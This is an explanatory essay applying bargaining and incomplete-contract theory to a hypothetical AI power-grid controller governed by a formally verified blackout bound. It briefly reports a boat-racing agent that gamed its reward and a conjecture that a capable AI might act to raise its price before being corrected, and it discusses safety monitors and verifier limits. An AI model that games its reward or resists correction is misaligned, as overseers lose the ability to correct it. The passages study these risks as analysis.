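*Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) completes Myerson's result for two parties by showing that the linear rules are the utilitarian ones with an "egalitarian tie-breaking", which applies when several outcomes have the same weighted sum.

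Fixed weights require the parties to compare their utilities, which the Nash solution does not. Multiplying all the authority's figures by six would describe the same preferences in a different unit and leave the Nash outcome unchanged. But under the utilitarian rule, the comparison in a calm decade would become 10 against 12, and the cautious mode would run all the time. The authority therefore has a reason to exaggerate how much it cares. The parties also have to keep the weights fixed, because once the decade is known, the party that gets nothing will ask for a higher weight.

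Relative utilitarianism partly answers the problem of units. It rescales each party's utility to run from 0 to 1 and then maximises the sum (Pivato, 2007, *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*). Baris (2018) found in *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* that this rule is efficient ex ante, compared with the Nash solution, when the parties face a lottery over future bargaining problems.

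On the grid, each party could expect at most 6 if its favourite mode ran in both decades. The plan that gives each an expected 5 scores 5/6 + 5/6, or about 1.67, the highest available. But if the parties rescale again in a calm decade, the developer's maximum is 10 and the authority's is 2. Every division of the hours then scores 1, so the original plan no longer scores higher than the alternatives. To prevent this, the parties would have to fix the scale when they sign.

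Some people will still object to a plan that leaves one side with nothing. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, examines a simpler version of this problem, in which an arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two people. The Nash solution prescribes a coin flip. But an arbitrator who maximises expected utility can't value the flip above both results, because its value is their average. Peitler argues that coin flips appeal to us partly for other reasons, such as protection against a biased arbitrator or the comfort of a visibly fair procedure. He also reports that arbitrators of the American Arbitration Association decide clearly for one side in over 94.5 per cent of cases. Other theorists value equal chances for their own sake and accept that the group's decision may not maximise expected utility. Neither view clearly entitles the authority to a second flip after it has lost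 the first.

### Reasons to delay signing

The Nash solution can also make a party want to wait. Suppose the developer and the operator don't know whether the government will subsidise controllers. Without a subsidy, they have 20 units to divide. With a subsidy, the developer gets 40 and the operator 20, and the subsidy's rules forbid them to transfer any of it.

| When they bargain | Developer's average | Operator's average |
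|---|---|---|
| After the government decides | 25 | 15 |
| Before, by the Nash solution | 20 | 20 |
| Before, by the Perles–Maschler solution | 25 | 15 |

If the developer and the operator wait, they split the 20 units evenly when there is no subsidy, which produces the averages in the first row. If they bargain early, the Nash solution gives the operator all 20 units when there is no subsidy, so both expect 20. The developer expects 5 less from agreeing early than from waiting, and so has a reason to stall.

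*The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game* (Perles and Maschler, 1981) proposes a rule under which the parties always prefer to agree at once. Two proposals, each the best efficient outcome for one party, move towards each other in small steps until they meet at the solution. The product of one party's loss and the other's gain is the same in every step. When the trade-off is a straight line, the proposals meet in the middle. Here the efficient averages run from (20, 20) to (30, 10), so the solution is (25, 15) and the developer gains nothing by waiting. According to *The Maschler-Perles Solution* (Rosenmüller, 2004), no other rule makes the parties always prefer to agree at once and also satisfies the usual conditions on how outcomes respond to changes in the units of utility.

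However, the rule removes the incentive to delay an agreement but not the incentive to reopen one. In the example with calm and stormy decades, it gives the same results as the Nash solution, an average of 3 when the parties bargain afterwards and 5 when they bargain beforehand. An authority that gets nothing in a calm decade would still want to renegotiate.

The rule's axioms also contradict one another when there are three parties, as in the grid. Perles proved this in *Non-existence of super-additive solutions for 3-person games* (1982). Calvo Ramón and Gutierrez (1994) offer a method for larger groups in *Extension of the Perles-Maschler Solution to N-Person Bargaining Games*, but it cannot satisfy all the original axioms.

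### When the parties disagree about the odds

So far the parties have agreed on the probabilities. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if everyone shares probabilities, a group that respects unanimous preferences and follows expected utility must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that this result does not extend well to people with their own subjective probabilities. They also distinguish respecting people's unanimous preferences before the uncertainty is resolved from respecting them afterwards.

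Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what follows for a jointly owned machine. Two players who disagree about how the world works choose a policy, which tells the machine what to do after every possible sequence of observations. Each judges the policy by its own beliefs. Critch proved that a policy is Pareto optimal for them only if it keeps adjusting their weights:

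new weight ∝ old weight × probability the player gave to what the machine observed

At each step, the machine chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of the players' expected utilities, with each player's expected utility calculated from that player's own beliefs.

The proof uses an imaginary hidden coin flip that decides at the start which player is right about the world, and that same player's goals are the ones to pursue. The initial weights are the coin's probabilities. A policy is Pareto optimal for the two players exactly when, for some initial weights, it is the best policy for a single agent that doesn't know how the coin landed. This agent learns about the coin by Bayes' rule, so evidence for player 1's beliefs makes it more likely that the coin favoured player 1, and the agent gives more weight to player 1's goals.

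Critch illustrates this with Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will show green. They could split the cake evenly for 20 each, or give it all to Alice if it looks red and all to Bob if it looks green. Under the second plan, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs, so both prefer it to the even split.

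Suppose the camera shows red. Alice's and Bob's weights, which were equal, are now 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. Alice therefore gets the whole cake, and Bob has lost his influence over its division because he was wrong about the camera.

No fixed weights can produce this policy. Whatever the colour, Alice gets the whole cake if her weight stays above 2/3, Bob gets it if her weight stays below 1/3, and they split it if her weight stays in between. Critch also checks the ties at 1/3 and 2/3 and finds that every fixed-weight policy leaves at least one of the two people expecting less than 27.

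Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the idea in a small simulation of an agent crossing a frozen lake. The first principal believed that every move succeeds, the second believed that moves fail 20 per cent of the time, and each wanted the agent to reach a different goal. When every move did succeed, the agent first headed for the second principal's goal, then turned towards the first principal's goal after eight moves. The second principal had given eight successes in a row a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent, so the first principal's relative weight had grown by a factor of about six.

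In a world where moves could fail, the agent's first move failed. The first principal had considered this impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero. Under the formula, the weight could never recover, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. A party to such an agreement should therefore be very careful about calling anything impossible.

The simulation also tracked how much the losing principal still expected to receive, which fell sharply when the agent turned away. Desai and colleagues warn that such parties "may be tempted to end cooperation". The policy is efficient given the principals' initial beliefs, but this does not give the loser a reason to stay.

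Critch acknowledges several other gaps. The theorem doesn't ensure that each player does better with an agreement than without one, and a policy that ignores one player completely can also be Pareto optimal. Players may misreport their beliefs or their alternatives. The theorem also assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she might do better to buy his information than to bet against him.

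### Gains that exist because someone is wrong

Alice and Bob each expect 27, but they can't both be right. If the true chance of red is *p*, Alice's expected payoff is 30*p* and Bob's is 30(1 − *p*). Alice does better than she would with an even split only if *p* is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3. Their combined payoff is always 30, compared with 40 if they share.

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called such agreement spurious unanimity. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997), he imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some expect the bridge to sweep away their old way of life, which they would welcome. The rest value that way of life and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience without threatening it. Mongin argues that a development agency shouldn't treat this agreement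 as a case for building the bridge, because its reasons can come only from the people's own, and those conflict.

Spurious agreement doesn't require anyone to be irrational. In the standard theory of subjective expected utility, it can arise whenever two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives an example in which two confident sides agree to go to war.

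But rejecting every agreement between people with different beliefs would also prevent useful trade. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a test that separates useful trade from betting. A change passes if everyone it affects prefers it under their own beliefs, and they would also all prefer it under some single set of probabilities. Those shared probabilities need not be anyone's actual belief.

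In one of their examples, two people bet a dollar each on the price of oil, and each thinks they have a 2/3 chance of winning. The bet fails the test because no shared probability would make it attractive to both. In another, Agnes gives her start-up a 90 per cent chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry gives it 30 per cent. He invests $1 million for half of a possible $10 million profit, because even by his estimate he gains 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million on average. This deal passes because it would still suit both if they shared Agnes's belief.

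The cake bet and the plan for calm and stormy decades are very different by this test, although both leave a loser with nothing. The plan makes both grid parties better off than bargaining later if the chance of a calm decade is between 1/6 and 5/6. They don't need to disagree about that chance, because the gain comes from using each mode when it is most valuable.

Some defenders of betting reply that probabilities merely describe how a person chooses, so a difference in beliefs deserves the same respect as a difference in tastes. Gilboa and colleagues accept that this view is coherent but point out that people criticise one another's probabilities and seek expert advice on them, which they rarely do with tastes. They also concede that their test is irrelevant where science can settle the probabilities, because rational parties would then stop disagreeing. In the later paper *No-betting Pareto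 under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the test may be too narrow for parties who are too uncertain to settle on one set of probabilities.

A more practical reply is that a bet could persuade two sides to cooperate even if one of them is bound to be disappointed. Critch studied the problem because each side may build its own machine if a joint one isn't attractive enough, and two nations might then start an arms race. The no-betting test can allow such a bet. If Alice and Bob would otherwise get no cake, they both gain from the bet at a shared probability of one half, where each expects 15. The bet fails the test only when they could have agreed to share instead.

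Mongin also doubts that agreement on probabilities is always a good guide. In his example, two people each secretly draw a ball from an urn of mostly black balls and a few white ones, then put it back. Someone who draws white thinks the other person probably drew black, and concludes that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. If both say so, an observer can infer that both drew white and that the number is even. Their shared judgement is wrong, although each reasoned correctly from what they knew.

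Something similar could happen on the grid if a blackout occurs only when the controller's software and the network's relays are both faulty. Suppose the developer has found a fault in the software, the operator has found one in the relays, and each thinks a fault on the other side is very unlikely. Both would sign an agreement that the blackout risk is low, even though together they know enough to tell that a blackout is coming. The parties should therefore exchange evidence before they compare conclusions.

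### A blackout bound under rival storm models

None of these theorists discusses formal safety specifications, so applying their work to the blackout bound is an inference. Suppose the annual chance of a severe storm is 10 per cent in the developer's model and 20 per cent in the authority's. As in the earlier storm example, the controller meets the agreed bound under the developer's model but not under the authority's.

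The parties could hide this disagreement by agreeing on the bound and leaving the choice of model to a later review. Suppose a pass is worth 10 to the developer but leaves the authority 20 worse off, because it gave up other safeguards in return for the bound. A fail costs the developer 20 in charges for the backup and is worth 10 to the authority. If each is 90 per cent sure that the review will choose its own model, each expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and both sign. But the developer gains on average only if the chance of a pass is above 2/3, and the authority only if it is below 1/3. Whatever the review decides, their combined loss is 10, and the party that loses 20 will want to reopen the agreement.

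Machine-readable world models make such a deal easier to detect. Before signing, the parties could evaluate the whole agreement, including its payments and penalties, on both storm models. If each party gains on both, the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement. For example, the developer might gain 10 a year from running the controller and promise 30 towards reserve power for households in any year with a severe storm. If the controller causes 25 in extra damage in such a year, households still gain 5. The developer's expected gain after these payments is 7 a year on its own model and 4 on the authority's, so both sides gain on either model. This check is stricter than the no-betting test, which requires only one shared set of probabilities under which both sides gain, but the parties don't have to search for that set.

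The developer and the authority also have to decide what new evidence is allowed to change. Under Critch's formula, it would change the weight given to each party's interests. Suppose that each year a balanced mode gives the developer and the authority 20 each, while other modes give one of them 30 and the other nothing, as with the cake. A year without a severe storm multiplies the developer's weight by 0.9 and the authority's by 0.8. If they start with equal weights, six such years raise the developer's share of the weight to 67 per cent, just above the two-thirds at which it gets everything. Even if the authority's model is correct, there is a 26 per cent chance of six years without a severe storm. Evidence about rare events accumulates slowly, so luck could easily give control to the party with the worse model.

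The parties could instead let evidence change only the storm model, not their priorities. They might give the two models equal weight at signing, update the weights by Bayes' rule each year, and run the verifier on the weighted average of the two storm probabilities.

| Storm model used by the verifier | Storm probability per year | Proved blackout risk | Passes the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's | 10% | 1 in 12,000 | Yes |
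| Authority's | 20% | 1 in 6,000 | No |
| Average at signing | 15% | 1 in 8,000 | No |
| Average after 12 years without a severe storm | 12% | 1 in 10,040 | Yes |

The controller would fail at first and would pass only after improvement or a long run of calm years. A developer confident in its own model will find this slow, and by Critch's theorem the parties may be passing up a bet that both would like. But the bet would endanger the bound. Critch's framework treats the bound as just one of the things the authority cares about, so it would count for less as the authority's weight fell. Averaging the models keeps the bound at 1 in 10,000 no matter who forecasts better.

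Both methods need observations that neither party can influence. If the developer's weight depends on its own logs, it has a reason to classify a severe storm as moderate, so an independent weather service should keep the record. The choice of method also matters to households, who never agreed to the odds but bear much of the damage if the developer wins a bet on storms by luck and a severe storm follows.

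## Who decides when the specification does not cover the case?

The developer's and the authority's storm models give different frequencies for severe storms, but both include storms. Suppose that by the fourth year 100,000 households on the grid have bought batteries, and another company's software charges them all at once whenever electricity is cheap. Neither model includes the batteries. The proof that the blackout risk is below 1 in 10,000 is still correct for the model, but it is no longer a good guide to the real grid.

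Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what happens in every situation that can arise. A specification that a computer can check can still be incomplete in this sense, because the check only removes mistakes in the reasoning, and gaps in what the specification covers have other causes.

### Gaps that correct proofs leave open

A proof inside the world model can't show that the model covers every relevant effect. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) criticises Dalrymple and colleagues on this point, arguing that a system can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if the whole class of models is wrong. Adding uncertainty to the model helps only if someone has thought of batteries as a possibility. Learning the model from data doesn't solve the problem either, because engineers must then check the learned model against reality, as *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) points out.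 Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the running system for signs that the model is inaccurate. That might reveal the batteries within days, but someone would still have to decide what to do about them.

The batteries can also make a defined term obsolete. Suppose a serious blackout means that at least 50,000 households lose supply at the meter for an hour. If a fault cuts off 60,000 homes for an hour and batteries keep the lights on in half of them, this still counts as a serious blackout, even though only 30,000 homes are dark. The parties may no longer want that result. Other definitions may fail to capture what the parties meant from the start. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations of rules into formal language usually get the syntax right but often get the meaning wrong.

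Finally, the verifier may return no answer. With batteries in the model, it might run for weeks without finding a proof or a counterexample. Some of this is unavoidable. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves the result in its title, and *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives limits on verification from the amount of information in a single case. On the grid, the more likely cause is a lack of computing time. The controller may run only while its proved risk is below the bound, and it still has a valid certificate for the old model. A strict reader would stop the controller until the verifier finishes, while a lenient one would let it run.

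### What control is worth

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguish specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else. In their theory, owning an asset means holding the residual rights over it. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a number of copies of a book, and the contract has no provision for a second print run. If new information makes another run profitable, whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print it.

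In their model, the parties can't describe such decisions in advance but can easily bargain over them once the situation arises. If the talks fail, the party with control can do as it likes, so it gets a larger share of the gains and has more reason to invest beforehand.

Applying Grossman and Hart's model to the grid is an inference, because they did not write about safety specifications. Suppose the developer and the operator could earn 20 units together by using the batteries to help balance the grid. The company with the right to decide how the grid uses the batteries could earn 12 without the other's help, and the other would then get nothing. Agreement adds 8, which the Nash solution splits equally, so the company with control gets 16 and the other gets 4.

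Now suppose the 20 units exist only if one company first spends 10 on learning to predict the batteries. The company with control gains 6 by doing this work, while the other would lose 6. If the developer has control but only the operator's engineers know enough to do the work, nobody does it.

The holder can't easily solve this by promising to use its control sparingly. Grossman and Hart point out that residual rights are powers nobody could specify in advance, so the parties can't write an enforceable promise about when to use them.

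In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) prove that a sole investor should have control, but show that this rule does not always hold when there are several investors. Their example is a yacht on which a tycoon entertains guests. The chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine worth 240 to the tycoon. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must share the 240 with both the skipper and the tycoon, so he gets only 80 and doesn't learn it. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef shares only with the tycoon, because other skippers are available. He then gets 120, which is more than he spends, so he learns the cuisine. He also does so if he owns the yacht himself.

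Suppose the skipper can also add 240 in value by spending 100 to study the local islands. If the chef owns the yacht, the skipper now gets too small a return to justify investing. If the skipper owns it, the chef has the same problem. Both invest only if the tycoon owns it. The tycoon invests nothing, but the others' work has no value without him.

The grid operator is probably closest to the tycoon, since better battery forecasts are worth nothing here unless the operator uses them. That is a reason to give the operator control even if the developer does most of the work. The reason weakens as the developer becomes harder to replace. In Hart and Moore's model, who has control makes no difference if every party is indispensable.

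Both theories count only the gains of the parties to the agreement, so they leave out the harm to households when a holder makes money by exposing them to blackouts. They also assume that the parties have time to negotiate. If a surge of charging threatens the grid within ten minutes, the holder acts without negotiating, and the parties lose whatever they could have gained by agreeing.

### Where control sits in a guaranteed-safe system

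An agreement may allocate residual control through its technical design without mentioning it. The choice of backup, for example, affects what each company earns during a dispute. Suppose the backup is the developer's own simpler controller, which lets the developer earn 12 from the batteries while the operator earns nothing. The developer then gets 16 of the 20. If the backup is the old control room and the earnings are reversed, the developer gets 4. Engineers who choose between two equally safe backups may therefore move 12 units from one company to the other without noticing.

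The power to update the world model is just as valuable, because an update can invalidate the developer's certificate. In the programme thesis, Dalrymple expects groups of stakeholders to make "go/no-go decisions about any new deployment". The batteries arrived when the controller was already running, so the stakeholders would have no decision to make unless the parties treated each model update as a new deployment.

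Whoever interprets the defined terms can decide whether a home running on its battery has lost power. The operator probably has a physical switch that disconnects the controller. Hart and Moore treat control over an asset as the power to exclude others from using it, and the switch gives the operator this power whatever the contract provides. A court might later order the operator to pay damages, but the controller would be off in the meantime. A developer that runs the controller on its own servers has a similar switch.

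Hart and Moore also prove that one party should control assets that are useless apart, such as a lock and its key. The world model and the certificate fit this description, because a certificate proves nothing without the model it refers to. If different companies controlled them, anyone who wanted to invest in the system would have to bargain with both companies. But if the developer controlled both the model and the certificate, it would be writing the test for its own product. The theorem covers only incentives to invest, so it doesn't account for this danger. On a power grid, the danger seems a good reason to divide control and accept some loss of investment.

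### The right to decide and the knowledge to use it

A party can hold the right to decide and still have little influence. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, a superior can overrule a subordinate, but both must make an effort to learn which projects are good. A superior who has learned nothing approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because the superior's own choice might be worse.

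Suppose the authority must approve every change to the world model, and the developer looks for changes that would work. The authority gains 10 from its own favourite change and, on average, 8 from the developer's favourite. If the authority investigates nothing, the developer has all the real authority. The developer finds a workable change 90 per cent of the time, so the authority can expect 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.

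Suppose the authority now hires engineers, who identify its favourite change half the time. The developer expects the authority to overrule it in those cases, so it has less reason to search. If its cost of searching rises with the square of its success rate, it searches half as hard and succeeds 45 per cent of the time. The authority can then expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.45 × 8 = 6.8, which is less than before, even if the engineers work for free. An authority that always knew the best change would get 10, so partial expertise can be worse than either no expertise or complete expertise.

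Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrongdoing and closer checks always improve behaviour. Falsifying logs is wrongdoing of this kind, so the regulator should check for it as closely as it can. It has more reason to hold back when it wants the developer to look for problems that nobody has yet described.

The developer may also deliberately keep the authority uninformed. In the model, a subordinate hides what it knows when its own chance of finding a good project exceeds the share of its best payoff that it would get from the superior's preferred project. With a 45 per cent chance and a 30 per cent share, the developer would rather not explain the batteries to the authority. If the developer had the formal right to decide, it would gain from a better-informed authority because it could accept or reject the authority's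 suggestions.

Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement between these two, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can reverse the decision at some loss to itself. If reversing an update does the authority 5 units of harm, it will reverse one that does it 8 units of harm but not one that does it 3. This could work for improvements to demand forecasts, which are easy to undo. It would work poorly for changes that might cause a blackout before anyone reviews them.

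A subordinate also has more real authority when its superior is overloaded, when decisions are urgent, or when several superiors must agree before they intervene. All of these could arise on the grid during a storm. A lack of knowledge also limits how the operator can use its switch. Once its staff have forgotten how to run the grid by hand, they can still turn the controller off, but they may not dare to.

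### AI alignment as incomplete contracting

The idea that instructions to an AI system are an incomplete contract comes from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), which compares a contract with a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", for much the same reasons that contracts have gaps. Designers can't think of everything, some goals are too costly or difficult to express, and some decisions are better left until more information is available.

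They then ask why incomplete contracts between people usually work. A worker whose contract pays for each box she moves will walk around a vase in her way, although the contract doesn't mention vases. She knows that courts and employers would treat the contract as if it included a duty not to break things, and she feels bound by that duty herself. A robot whose reward function contains only the contract's written terms knocks the vase over. They conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need AI systems that can predict what a community would regard as wrongful.

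This points to a disadvantage of formal specifications, though extending the argument from rewards to specifications is an inference. A court might well find that an ordinary contract implies a duty to report the batteries, but a verifier applies only the terms it receives. The parties could let a court add such duties, but they would give up some of the certainty they wanted from a formal text.

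Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield briefly discuss renegotiation. Designers can fix an AI system's behaviour early, with little information, or later, with more. If an early choice proves wrong, they will want to change it, which creates a risk of hold-up. In contracts between people, one side has to pay the other to accept new terms, and the original contract determines where the bargaining starts. The authors suggest that a very capable AI system might also need to be "bought out" of its first reward function, and might act beforehand to raise its price. Designers should therefore choose the first reward with later changes in mind. A system that is uncertain about its true reward might even welcome correction.

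On the grid, the companies are more likely than the controller to bargain in this way. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it then has no reason to seek more. A controller built this way gains nothing from stretching the definition of a blackout, but its developer may. The point about starting terms applies to both. If the developer's fee depends on a certificate for the old world model, the developer can demand compensation before it agrees to include the batteries.

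Later researchers have extended the analogy and criticised it. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies it to language models, for which a complete contract would have to define the right reward for every possible input-output pair. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes the 2018 paper as mostly a conceptual framework and instead offers a mathematical principal-agent model. The criticism is fair for the passage on renegotiation, which contains no model. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves call their ideas about highly strategic AI speculative.

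### One holder, a joint veto, an arbiter or a cautious default

The battery example shows how several allocations of control affect a developer that could spend 10 to create the 20 units.

| Who decides about the batteries | Developer receives | Operator receives | Developer's net after spending 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 16 | 4 | 6 |
| Operator alone | 4 | 16 | −6 |
| Both must agree | 10 | 10 | 0 |
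| An outsider who can sell its consent | 6.7 | 6.7 | −3.3 |
| Nobody; a backup runs and costs the developer 6 in fees | 7 | 13 | −3 |

A single party with the right to decide uncovered cases can act quickly and has a good reason to invest, but it may use that right in ways the others never expected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies this risk when firms control unforeseen uses of personal data. When individuals have control, they grow tired of requests for consent and refuse by default. Households might react the same way if they had to approve every new use of their batteries.

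A joint veto prevents such abuse but allows each party to block a change until the others pay. Hart and Moore derive the standard advice against shared vetoes for the case where people invest in skills. They note that the advice can fail when people build a physical asset together, because whoever owns the finished asset can keep the proceeds. A world model is closer to such an asset than to a skill, since its holder can use it without the people who improved it. Suppose each company could make its own improvement to the model for 9 units, and each improvement were worth 20 on the same terms as before. If the developer had control, the operator would get only 4 from its own improvement, so only the developer would invest and the joint gain would be 20 − 9 = 11. With a joint veto, each would get 10, so both would invest and the joint gain would be 22.

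An arbiter could decide later, with better information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list this among the good reasons to leave a contract incomplete. Hart and Moore's theory is less favourable to outsiders, because an outsider with control takes part of the gain. In one of their examples, two people need the same asset. Each keeps two-thirds of what an extra unit of investment adds if they and an outsider decide by majority vote who may use the asset, compared with three-quarters if a coin toss decides. This objection is much weaker if the arbiter has a fixed salary and can't sell its decisions. Such an arbiter would still depend on the parties for information, so the company that knows most about batteries might have the real authority.

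With a cautious default, the backup takes over whenever a case is not covered. This protects households while the companies argue, but the company that loses less from the backup can stall for longer. Somebody must also decide when a case is not covered. An automatic monitor that checks the world model every hour and raises a false alarm once in 1,000 checks would wrongly switch to the backup about nine times a year. The developer would want a less sensitive monitor, and the authority might want a more sensitive one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds that monitoring of running systems is the most mature method in its field but gives guarantees for only one or a few steps ahead. A monitor could therefore confirm that the next charging command is safe without showing that the grid will be stable in the evening.

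Control could also depend on the verifier's result, as in the certification scheme that Zhang and Xu propose for AI agents. On the grid, the parties would have to add a rule for when the verifier returns no answer. If no answer counted as a pass, the developer could profit from a controller too complicated to check. If it counted as a failure, an authority that wanted concessions could insist on a world model too detailed to verify. Counting it as a failure is safer for households, and the parties could limit abuse of that rule by agreeing at the start on limits to the verifier's computing time and the model's detail.

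The parties can give different rights to different holders. The authority could order the backup in most cases, while the operator keeps its switch for emergencies that develop too fast for the authority to respond. Whichever company improves the world model could decide how to use the improvement, provided that the verifier passes the result and the authority accepts the evidence behind it. The length of the licence also affects bargaining power. If the licence continues until everyone agrees to change it, a party that likes the present terms can keep them by withholding agreement. If it lapses every two years unless all three renew it, the party that would lose least from a lapse has the advantage, and that is unlikely to be the operator once the old control room has closed.

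## What keeps a party that is growing stronger inside the agreement?

An agreement can suit every party when they sign it and still break up later without any violation. Each party can go on comparing what it expects from staying with what it could get by leaving, and the value of leaving may grow. Economists therefore apply the participation constraint at every date, after every course of events that might lead up to it:

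value of staying from now on ≥ value of leaving now − penalty for leaving

Suppose the developer and the operator have 10 units to divide each year, and either can leave the agreement without penalty. In the first year, each could get 3 on its own. From the second year, the developer could get 6 on its own because its AI systems have improved, while the operator could still get only 3. With an equal split, both would stay in the first year, but the developer would leave in the second because it could get 6 instead of 5. With a split of 6 to 4 in the developer's favour, neither company would gain by leaving in any year.

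An operator that foresees this can ask for more while the developer is still weak. The developer would get only 3 on its own in the first year, so the operator can ask for as much as 7, but this makes up for little of its later loss. With a discount factor of 0.9, a permanent equal split would be worth 50 to the operator, an equal split followed by 4 a year would be worth 41, and 7 followed by 4 a year would be worth 43.

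If the developer's later alternative is 8 instead of 6, no split can keep both companies in the agreement, because they can get a total of 11 by separating and only 10 by staying together. The households on the grid might still lose from the separation, since their safety is not included in the 10.

### How far the terms have to move

In the standard theory, the parties should keep the terms fixed until one of them would otherwise leave, and then change them just enough to keep that party. *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (Thomas and Worrall, 1988) derives this rule for a firm and a worker who can both walk away at any time. The worker dislikes risk and the firm doesn't, so the firm protects the worker against swings in the wage that other employers pay. For each level of that outside wage, a range of contract wages keeps both sides in.

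Suppose the contract wage is 20 when the outside wage jumps to 26, and the worker would now leave if paid less than 23. The firm raises the wage to 23. It doesn't need to pay 26, because a worker who left would lose the contract's protection against bad years. If the outside wage then drops to 22, the contract wage stays at 23, unless the firm would now rather dismiss the worker and hire someone else. In that case, the wage falls just enough for the firm to keep the worker.

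Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, extended the rule to two households that help each other through bad harvests without a court to enforce their promises. The paper describes the terms by the ratio of the households' marginal utilities, which compares how much each would value a little more income. Each state of the world has a range of ratios at which both households stay in the agreement. If the last ratio lies within the new range, it stays the same. Otherwise, it moves to the nearest end of that range. The rule requires at least one party to dislike risk, because parties that didn't mind risk would have no reason to prefer steady terms.

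The same reasoning shows why a temporary gain in strength may change nothing. Suppose the developer's alternative is 3 or 6 each year, at random and with equal probability, and that it values each year's income by its logarithm, a common way to represent dislike of risk. In a year when its alternative is 6, it will accept a steady share *c* if

log *c* ≥ (1 − δ) log 6 + δ (log 3 + log 6)/2

At a discount factor of 0.9, any share above about 4.4 keeps the developer in the agreement even when its alternative reaches 6, so an equal split of 5 is enough. At 0.3, the developer needs about 5.4. The operator then raises the developer's share from 5 to 5.4 the first time the alternative reaches 6, and the share stays at 5.4 when the alternative falls back to 3.

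That last step may seem too generous, but Ligon and colleagues show that the parties do better if the terms depend on past events, because a party that helps today can then expect a reward later. In an earlier model by Coate and Ravallion, the terms instead go back to their starting point whenever possible. Ligon and colleagues cite a similar result to their own by Dixit, Grossman and Gul about two political parties whose power fluctuates, where each party's share reflects its past support as well as its present standing.

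Ligon and colleagues tested their model on data from three Indian villages. The model explained how households' consumption responded to changes in their income, and did better than Coate and Ravallion's version in each of several tests. It explained differences between households less well, since wealthier households consumed less than it predicted. This is fairly good evidence that people without a court to enforce their agreements adjust terms in roughly this way, although sharing grain is very different from licensing an AI controller.

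In *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, Kocherlakota (1996) found that sufficiently patient parties in these models should eventually share their risks fully, while less patient ones should always share them only in part. An earlier Kocherlakota paper, *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing Without Commitment*, showed that if the parties can sustain any fully efficient arrangement, their terms will eventually settle on one.

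But these results depend on luck changing over time. A household with a good harvest stays because it may need help next year. A developer whose alternative has permanently risen to 6 has no such reason to stay and will reject a share of 5, however patient it is.

Applying the rule to the grid is an inference. The companies could agree to keep the licence fee fixed unless one of them proves that it has a better alternative, and then to change the fee by the smallest amount that keeps that company in the agreement. The rule should cover only money. If it also covered the blackout bound, a developer with a good offer from abroad could obtain a looser bound instead of a higher fee, and households would bear the added risk of blackouts.

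### Why a weakening party may block the deal

So far the operator has accepted a smaller share as the developer grew stronger, but it may prefer to prevent that growth. Suppose the operator can keep the AI controller off the grid by signing a permanent contract for its old control room. If it signs, it gets 6 units a year and the developer gets 2, which wastes 2 of the 10 units. If the operator deploys the controller instead, it must close the control room. From the following year the developer could then secure 8 units a year, leaving the operator with 2.

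Both companies would prefer a permanent split of 7 for the operator and 3 for the developer. The developer would happily promise this now, but next year it could get 8 by breaking the promise. The most it can credibly offer is everything it has today, which is all 10 units in the first year. The operator compares

blocking: 6/(1 − δ)

deploying, at best: 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

The operator blocks if the value of blocking, 6/(1 − δ), is larger than the most it can get from deploying, 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives 6 > 10(1 − δ) + 2δ, or 6 > 10 − 8δ, which is true whenever the discount factor δ is above 1/2. At a discount factor of 0.9, blocking is worth 60 and deploying at most 28. Patience makes this problem worse, because a patient operator cares more about the years in which it will be weak.

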